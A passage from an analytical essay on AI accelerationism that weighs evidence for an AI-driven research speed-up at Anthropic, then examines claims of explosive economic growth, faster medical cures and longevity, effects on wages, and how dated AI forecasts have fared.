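However, the feedback may not have stabilized, so a doubled pace could be the first year of a runaway loop or a one-time boost that is already fading. The table shows three possibilities, using Charles Jones's growth equation with λ and β both set to 0.7 and assuming that growth in staff and chips keeps tripling research input every year. It gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the old pace.

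| AI's contribution | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time boost from tools that never improve | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| A loop of strength 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A loop of strength 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 9.3 |

All three start from the same doubling, and they are hard to distinguish with only one year of data. If a one-time boost had doubled the pace in October 2025 and then faded as in the first row, progress would still have averaged about 1.6 times the old pace over the following year, which is inside METR's confidence interval. However, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, which counts against a fading boost.

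In this example, even holding the pace at double requires research input to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so AI has to triple everyone's output again every year. Cotra makes the general point that if the doubled pace lasts for several years while hiring and chip supplies grow as before, AI's contribution must be increasing steadily, and a one-time boost would no longer be a good explanation.

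The staff polls give another rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* put the threshold at about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 AECI points a year. Even if the polls' whole twelvefold gain in labour had come within that year, it would equal about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The two indexes aren't identical, and the gain from the newest models could be larger than the average. But when experiments are scarce, a twelvefold gain in labour raises total research effort by less than twelvefold, so the true figure could also be well below 9%.

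### Could something else explain the speed-up?

Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the earlier trend, but it is only one data point. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises the possibility that the improvement came from using more chips. Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't keep repeating.

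METR says it is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This is probably its most useful finding, because outsiders can't see how much computing power Anthropic uses. But a company can also use more chips to run AI agents that write code and analyse experiments. That still counts as AI speeding up research, but if the number of agents grows mainly because the company pays for more chips, the loop depends on outside inputs. METR saw figures on agent spending, but the public version doesn't show how much of AI's contribution came from better agents and how much from running more of them.

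A second possibility is that Mythos was a one-time jump. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had changed little apart from Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. The chart has too few models to show whether the lasting speed-up is a factor of 1.6 or 1.9.

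The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. After METR's study, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread started in 2024. On Epoch's public index, the best models began improving roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. (These models work through a problem in steps before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning, by practising on problems and getting rewarded for success.) The acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

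Each company has therefore had one doubling, a year or more apart. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, a big expansion of reinforcement learning, which came later at Anthropic. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's doubling in 2024, because the assistants weren't good enough then.

METR concedes that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. But it argues that AI accounts for most of the higher pace now. OpenAI's pace stayed high for a long time after its own break, however, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic doesn't show that the cause has changed. METR may have good evidence of a change, but Anthropic redacted it. On public information alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as plausible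 as METR's.

Finally, the AECI may exaggerate progress because it uses tasks that are easy to grade, and models can do better on those than on real work. In earlier work listed in its *Notes*, METR found that roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, weren't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

METR also lists this as a limitation, but notes that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Whether the AECI overstates or understates that growth, the objection matters more for the loop than for the measured speed-up. The scores of Anthropic's models could rise twice as fast on well-specified tasks while their help with the rest of research improved at the old rate.

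### Naam's evidence from OpenAI

Ramez Naam, who estimated that the loop is five to ten times short of sustaining itself, also thinks this gap between tests and real work is large and growing. He supported this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs inside their own companies.

Naam looks at the length of real research task that OpenAI's models can complete 80% of the time. He finds that between June and October it grew far more slowly than predicted by extrapolations of METR's time horizon or by *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a rapid takeoff. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data on real work when they built their models. But he thinks tests with clear right answers leave out most of what makes real work hard.

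If Naam's "five to ten times stronger" refers to the same kind of strength as in the example above, the loop would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and would speed up steady progress by only 11 to 25%. METR's central estimate implies more than double that strength, but its low figure of 1.3 implies a strength close to Naam's range. If the feedback has stabilized, both estimates put the loop below the threshold but differ on how far below.

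Naam's measure is more relevant to the loop because it covers the work that AI researchers actually do. But it spans only four months, and employees choose which tasks to give the AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length may barely rise even though the models have become much more useful. Research can also speed up without AI completing longer tasks, since an agent that reliably does hundreds of two-hour jobs in parallel could save a team a great deal of time.

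Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, so he and METR have mostly studied different companies. Anthropic's loop could be stronger than OpenAI's, or the two could be about equally strong and look different because one measure uses tests and the other uses real work. Publishing the same measure for both companies would settle which explanation is right.

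### What the independent measures show

Independent measures show that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April of that year, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

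This supports the accelerationists' claim that progress isn't slowing down, but not the claim that AI caused the speed-up. People invented reasoning models, and the AI systems of early 2024 could give them only modest help. A good new training method can evidently double the pace of progress by itself. Nostalgebraist notes that since the speed-up, the best score on Epoch's index has risen at a roughly steady rate, and the pace hasn't doubled again for the industry as a whole.

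Anthropic's pace could double in late 2025 without a similar acceleration in the industry's best score, partly because Anthropic had been behind. When a slower company speeds up and overtakes the leader, the best score may rise only a little faster than before. The indexes also differ. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

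METR's time horizon seems better suited to the question, since it is based on software and research tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the horizon's doubling time changes by less than 10% however the data are analysed. The horizons themselves are less certain. METR estimates the length of each task only from the people who completed it, and counting those who failed raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert.

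The measure is also close to its ceiling. METR warned in May 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's newer tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The data are getting worse just when a break in the trend would be most informative.

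Counting discoveries avoids the problem of a ceiling. In August 2026 METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. A discovery is a finished piece of work, so a model that only gets better at passing tests won't add to the count. But the count depends on how much people search. If cheap AI tools lead a thousand more people to hunt for software flaws, the number of reported flaws will rise even if the tools find no more per hour. Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to AI research, but the biggest laboratories keep many of their best algorithms secret.

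### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has published much more dramatic numbers about automation than about progress. Its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also runs an internal test of how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic reported these figures itself, that nobody has audited them, and that they came out days after the company filed to sell shares.

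Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. His argument depends on the new code being about as useful as the old.

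In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is so large that some of it is probably real, but a task can count as led by Claude even if it contributes little to the next model. If Anthropic hands over its most routine work first, Claude could lead most of the tasks and still account for much less than half of the progress.

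Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to overall progress. The gain is 52-fold on a single optimisation test, about twelvefold in staff's estimates of their own productivity, eightfold in code and about twofold in model capabilities. This is what one would expect if AI helps greatly with some parts of research while experiments, judgement and chips limit the rest. It is also a good reason not to treat any of the larger figures as the speed of AI progress.

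People may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expects speed to overstate value, since people often use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. It also saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported.

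McCandlish said on November 5 that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The most useful addition would be the evidence behind METR's 80% guess, or at least enough of it for outsiders to test nostalgebraist's explanation.

### Observations that would settle it

Anthropic's next few models will help to separate the three cases in the table. If the company keeps hiring and adding chips at the old rate, a one-time boost should fade, and the pace of progress should return towards normal within about two years. If the pace stays at double the old one, the loop is real but well short of sustaining itself. If the pace reaches three or four times the old one by late 2027, without faster growth in computing power, that would be strong evidence that the loop is near or past the threshold. The measure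 of progress would have to include messy work, since scores on easily graded tasks could accelerate without similar gains elsewhere.

Progress at OpenAI and Google can test METR's explanation. Both companies have capable coding agents and adopted reasoning models early. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, their progress should speed up a second time as their researchers use agents more heavily. If it doesn't, a late switch to reinforcement learning becomes the better explanation for Anthropic's speedup, unless Anthropic's agents turn out to be much better than theirs.

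The most direct test of whether AI progress can sustain itself would be to stop adding people and chips, including the chips that run AI agents, and see whether models keep improving just as fast for a year. No company is likely to do that on purpose, but a chip shortage could force it. If progress slowed sharply, AI would still be speeding up research, but the earlier pace would have depended on adding more people and chips.

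A laboratory could learn nearly as much from a smaller experiment. It could randomly give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with equal numbers of chips, and compare how much each group improves training over a few months. Teams often share their discoveries, which would blur the comparison, and a few months might be too short for the best ideas to produce results. But the experiment would directly estimate how much one step in capability adds to research. If each extra point on the capabilities index made a team 3% more productive, the threshold would be far off. At 15% or more, progress could probably sustain itself, even if people were still making all the important decisions.

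## Would faster AI progress bring growth, cures and longer lives?

Accelerationists assume that AI systems that improved themselves would soon benefit people outside the laboratory. Those benefits would depend on factories, hospitals and clinical trials as well as on AI, and the evidence that they would follow is much weaker than the evidence that the models are improving.

### What accelerationists promise

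In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) measures abundance by falling prices. When something gets cheaper, its buyers have money left over, as if they had received a raise. He thinks that if intelligence and energy became almost free, physical goods could become "as cheap as pencils". Fortune (2023) reported his estimate that the American economy could grow by 100% a year, instead of 2.1%, if AI could do everything people do. At that rate, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

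Economists who write about "explosive growth" usually mean something slower. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as world economic growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the current rate in rich countries. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure. They later founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, with Matthew Barnett, whose argument about extinction and delay came up earlier.

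Even these allies disagree about timing. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to drive substantial growth in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 years or more. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to take over all remote work. He therefore seems to expect a long gap between capable AI and a transformed economy.

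Promises of much longer lives predate the current AI boom. In 2003 Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who had turned to the biology of ageing, co-founded the Methuselah Foundation to "make 90 the new 50 by 2030", according to The Week's *The quest for immortality* (2026). De Grey told The Good Men Project that he expects longevity escape velocity in the second half of the 2030s, but sees at least a 10% chance that it won't come for a century. In 2018 Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would arrive around 2028 to 2030, according to the encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity*. By 2024 his prediction was 2029 to 2035, Everlife Capital's *Longevity Escape Velocity* reports.

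### How copied workers could multiply output

Investors can usually add machines much faster than the workforce can grow, so each extra machine brings in less because there are too few people to run it. AI that could do a person's job would remove this limit. A company could spend its earnings on AI workers as well as machines, and together they would earn the money to buy more of both.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000. Their model gives growth of about 30% a year, even without new inventions, if an AI worker at that price is as productive as the average American and society invests a fifth of its income. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, and at $150,000 a worker the same formula gives growth of only 6%. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate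 that would close this tenfold gap in about eight years. The calculation leaves out robots, which physical work would need.

More AI workers would also mean more researchers. For the economy as a whole, returns to research are about 0.32, far below the estimates of around 1 for AI software. Growth can still accelerate because AI would increase other inputs too. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if 1% more workers and machines raise output by more than 0.68%, and economists usually expect an increase close to 1%.

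Natural resources wouldn't stop this process early on. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. Building power stations and factories fast enough looks harder. China grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, which is half the rate explosive growth requires.

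Computing power is growing quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that the world's hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the chips that companies are now installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But an agent that needs frequent help is not equivalent to a worker, and the model requires AI that can replace people in nearly every task.

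### Why the slow tasks matter so much

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to science. As in AI research, slow tasks limit how much a project can speed up. If AI makes 80% of the work in a project instantaneous, the project runs only five times faster.

An economy has more ways around a bottleneck than a single project does. People whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the slow tasks, and customers can buy more of whatever has become cheap. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between the tasks that AI can do and the ones it can't. If f is the share of tasks that AI can't do and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, with σ below 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the growth in total output simplifies to

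(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if AI does 80% of tasks | Output if AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 9 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 214 times | 2,154 times |

The first row is Amdahl's law. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery, which measures how easily firms can swap one for the other, range from about 0.45 to 0.87 for American firms. Elasticities like these would allow enormous growth even if people still did a tenth of all tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu think an elasticity below about a third could block such growth.

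The larger numbers in the table are too high to take literally, because they are based on the assumption that AI supplies unlimited work on every task it can do. If AI added only nine times as much work as people did before, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The gains also have to come quickly to count as explosive. A hundredfold rise requires growth of about 30% a year if it happens over 17 years, but only about 6% a year over 80.

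### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most other workers, so software offers the best early test of how bottlenecks affect output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared what developers did after they started using an AI tool with what similarly active developers did a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

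Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is ready and publish it, and AI had sped up those steps less.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, but the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

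Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. An elasticity that low would block explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model if it applied to the whole economy and never changed, but neither condition is certain. Software companies have had only a few years to reorganise around these tools, and the study leaves out programs that firms write for their own use. Newer tools have also helped more with the final step. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the gain from all three generations.

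Results elsewhere are also uneven. Demirer and colleagues note that most studies of particular tasks find productivity gains of 15 to 50%, although one randomised trial found that coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. Radiology staff numbers have risen while more than 250 algorithms have come into use, even though people once expected AI to take over the field. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, published by Faster, Please!, explains that radiologists also advise surgeons and use a patient's history to interpret scans.

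Slow gains now could still be followed by fast ones. Noah Smith argues in his newsletter Noahpinion that a technology typically does little for an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises very fast for a while before leveling off, as happened with electric power and computer-controlled machines. If AI follows this pattern, a 30% gain in releases is weak evidence of what would happen once AI could also do the reviewing. But industries would probably reach that point at different times, which would spread the growth over many years.

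Official statistics miss some of the benefits that people get free, as an accelerationist might also point out, but probably not enough to hide explosive economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

### Quick proofs and slow trials

AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, says that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Each of the seven Millennium problems carries a million-dollar prize. The prize rules call for two years of scrutiny after publication, so the solution can't have met that requirement yet. But mathematicians can check a proof without waiting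 for anything in the physical world, and software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

Medicine has no such shortcut. Even if a model predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein, the molecule may be toxic or the protein may have little to do with the disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) forecasts that AI will produce many more drug candidates and perhaps better ways of choosing doses, but it stresses that a prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

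Drug development was getting harder before AI arrived. OpenAI reports that the cost of drug development doubles roughly every nine years, and that clinical trials take almost seven and a half years on average. If the earlier laboratory work takes another five years, AI that did all of it overnight would make the whole process only 1.7 times faster. Jacob Trefethen says in Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* that most bottlenecks lie outside discovery.

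Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that clinical trials could take one year. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that their length has little to do with how confident researchers are in a drug. Finding 1,000 patients at ten hospitals and satisfying regulators both take time. An extract in Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2026) adds that chronic diseases can take years or decades to cause disability or organ failure, the outcomes that matter most. AI also needs detailed human data to design better drugs, and much of that data comes from early trials.

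More effective drugs could shorten some trials, though. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Covid vaccines took days to design and less than a year to test and authorise, partly because so many people were catching the virus that differences between the vaccine and placebo groups showed up quickly. A drug to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would be much harder to test quickly, unless regulators accepted an early sign, such as a change in the blood, in place of the disease itself.

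A shortage of trials weakens the argument for speed more than the length of each trial does. If testing always takes the same time, drugs that AI helps discover earlier still reach patients earlier. But if hospitals can test only a fixed number of drugs at a time, more candidates just make the queue longer, and AI would help mainly by picking better ones. If AI raised the share of tested drugs that work from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same hospitals would produce twice as many cures. The best evidence for the accelerationists would therefore be a higher success rate in late-stage trials, and a larger number of AI-designed molecules would be much weaker evidence.

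Research as a whole may have a similar problem. The number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years, but *How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that this growth has not sped up progress. It compares using AI to produce more research with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up traffic.

### Does medicine need a bigger economy?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, agree that better medical research won't be enough, but they see this as a reason to speed up general-purpose AI. They point out that nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much governments spent on medicine. The scanners need liquid helium to cool their magnets, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, all of which came later from other industries. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped few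 patients until the 1940s, when engineers mass-produced it using methods from the production of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

Barnett and colleagues think pushing human lifespans past 120 will similarly require industries that don't exist yet, such as one that makes machines small enough to repair cells. They expect AI agents that can do almost any job to build those industries. If they are right, the popular compromise of speeding up AI for medicine while holding back general-purpose agents would give up much of the medical benefit.

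Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Barnett, supports this with figures for the United States. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 points of that to research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. They also list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that pure reasoning is enough for six. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

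The 0.4 points probably understate the value of research. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has improved it, so some of the growth from investment also depends on research. Wartime governments paid for penicillin factories instead of waiting for economic growth to make antibiotics practical. A government today could do the same for a promising treatment without automating everything else.

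Even so, Barnett and colleagues argue convincingly that a cure needs much more than an idea, so the promised medical gains depend on the promised economic growth. If ending ageing requires an economy many times larger than today's, people now in their seventies will benefit only if explosive growth arrives soon. Erdil's own dates for that growth would be too late for most of them.

### What longevity escape velocity would take

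De Grey treats ageing as an engineering problem, in which doctors repair the body's accumulated damage instead of fighting one disease at a time. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argues that even a modest success would encourage further progress. If the first treatments gave a 60-year-old twenty extra years, for example, researchers would have that time to develop better treatments.

Longevity escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by more than twelve months per calendar year, and past progress has been much slower. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* reports that American life expectancy rose from about 45 years in 1900 to over 77, or about three months per year. It has recently grown by about 0.05% a year, which is only two weeks. Many of the earlier gains also came from saving children, which doesn't extend the lives of people who are already old.

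An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would make a 70-year-old as safe as a 62-year-old is now and add only about eight years of life. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, curing it would add about three years. To keep people at escape velocity, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by about 8% every year. After thirty years, death rates would be about a thirteenth of today's.

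De Grey's focus on damage makes sense because curing separate diseases is unlikely to produce cuts that large for that long. According to a Nature Aging study cited by Bank of America, radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". De Grey wants to slow those processes, so the historical trend can't prove him wrong.

The trend makes the early dates hard to believe. De Grey's 12 to 15 years leave time for about two consecutive trials of average length. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, said in 2025 that he hoped people could control ageing within 20 to 30 years. He has good reason to be optimistic about AI in medicine, yet he hopes for this a decade or more after Kurzweil's latest date.

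### Who would get the gains?

Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize both expect AI to make people rich, but they disagree about wages. Andreessen thinks technology raises workers' pay by making them more productive, as it has for 300 years. He also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that AI able to replace human labour could leave people earning too little to live on.

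Barnett has the better argument if AI can do every job. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to offer, but not that they will be paid decently for it. If an AI could do an office job for $15,000 a year, few employers would pay a person much more, and that figure would fall as computers got cheaper. Andreessen's view fits a world where some tasks still require people. Their work then becomes more valuable because everything else depends on it. But those same tasks hold back growth. Accelerationists who promise both explosive growth and rising wages are therefore assuming both that AI can do every job and that some tasks still require people.

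Between these extremes, pay depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as remove jobs. The remaining work may require more skill and pay better if AI handles the routine parts of a job, but if it handles the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Autor and Thompson think it is very hard to know which occupations will do well.

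Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that low wages needn't mean poverty, because people could live on investments, pensions and welfare payments instead. They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate, and say that if American tax revenues rose in proportion, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and the small minority of citizens receive generous benefits. AI would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and humanity would be in the position of the citizens.

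They support their optimism that new wealth will be shared by pointing to rich democracies, where social spending has risen from under 10% to between 15 and 35% of national income over the past century. That is good evidence that voters can get a share of new wealth. But during that century, governments and employers also needed people to work, and workers could strike. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht wants institutions to catch up before automation goes much further, so that people don't come to depend on welfare they have little power to defend.

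Competition could also spread the gains without government help. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. The price of AI has been falling thirteenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that AI companies are passing on much of their progress to customers. But cheap AI can lower the cost of living only to a limited extent. If it made the things that take up a fifth of a family's income free, the family's money would stretch 25% further.

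Barnett and colleagues concede that people with almost no capital could end up destitute, though they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. But most people live outside rich democracies, and a country with few AI companies to tax, whose main export is cheap labour, could lose its income long before anyone offered it a share of the new wealth.

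## Which dated forecasts have accelerationists made, and how have they fared?

The growth and cures that accelerationists promise depend on when capable AI arrives, and they disagree about that with one another as much as with their critics. Some of the people keenest to speed AI up have predicted that it would take decades to transform the economy. Many of those who expect an intelligence explosion within a year or two want to slow it down or prevent it. A forecast that comes true is therefore evidence about the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't settle what that pace should be.

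Many accelerationist claims have no date. Verdon and bayeslord's founding notes describe a direction for civilisation without a timetable, and Andreessen's estimate that the economy could grow by 100% a year applies only once AI can do everything people do. Kurzweil, by contrast, has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and in 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In the test, judges chat by text with a machine and several people, and try to tell which is the machine. The bet's rules require two-hour interviews rather than short chats. The deadline is three years away.

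### Altman's forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), wrote that 2025 had brought agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". He doesn't call himself an accelerationist in the essay, and he proposes solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he shares the accelerationists' hope that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

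His claim about 2025 held up well for programming. By September of that year, customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of over $500 million a year. Agents for everyday errands did less well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, note that in July 2025 OpenAI showed its ChatGPT agent booking a trip, but that such agents struggled to attract many users.

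The forecast for 2026 looks right too, at least in mathematics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Most people would call a new proof of an open problem a novel insight. A strict reader could also require a new concept, since a model can prove a famous conjecture without inventing one. Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a concept that would interest a mathematician even slightly.

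The claim about robots is much harder to grade. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called Altman's list a bold prediction, subject to what "may" and the other terms turn out to mean. Robots have welded cars for decades, which is a task in the real world, and "may" allows for nothing happening. Two other accelerationists once wrote a much stricter test, in which a robot must empty an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet in less than 120% of the time a person needs, with mistakes that risk breaking a dish in fewer than 1% of attempts. If no robot can do that by the end of 2027, Altman's forecast will have failed as far as households are concerned.

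### Accelerationists who expected slow progress

The dishwasher test comes from a bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They thought a LessWrong post had strongly overstated the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years, which it put at over 30%. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run worth $1 billion and a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They bet that at most one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted, one for each date.

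Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu followed in December. Barnett still stood by only the prediction about the dishwasher. He explained that he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and that the best score at the time was only about 7%. When he later downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% of them just needed the right formula. The record score had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. He also noticed that computing power for training had been doubling every six months, fast enough to pass their threshold in time.

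The loss changed his longer forecasts less than one might expect. His median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, although he thought the most likely single year was around 2034. He argued that doing well on a handful of tests is very far from reshaping the economy. The bet couldn't test this claim, because five of its seven milestones were test scores or spending on computers.

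His later forecasts are about the economy itself. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), Barnett expects substantial growth in 10 to 15 years and Erdil expects it in about 35, with "substantial" meaning more than 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil expected all remote work to be automated by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier. The two were then starting Mechanize to automate all work, so they can't have been hoping it would take that long.

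Besiroglu explained the reasoning to Patel. AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, such as mastering complex games or using language, and each had taken about a thousandfold increase in computing power. He thought computing power could grow perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres and power stations took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that is enough for about one more major ability. He listed several that might still be missing, including staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do. He also disliked the term "intelligence explosion" and compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion" when farming, transport, law and finance had all changed together.

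This argument is weaker than it was in April 2025, because AI systems have since become far better at staying coherent over long tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons. That improvement took about a year rather than three. The claim that economic change needs much more than clever software has held up better, since 2026's advances in mathematics and coding have not yet produced anything like an economic boom. Erdil was also right about a smaller forecast, that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, though he added that nobody's job consists only of booking flights.

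### How AI 2027 and the expert panels did

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, comes from people who want AI development to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They included many numbers so they could check it later.

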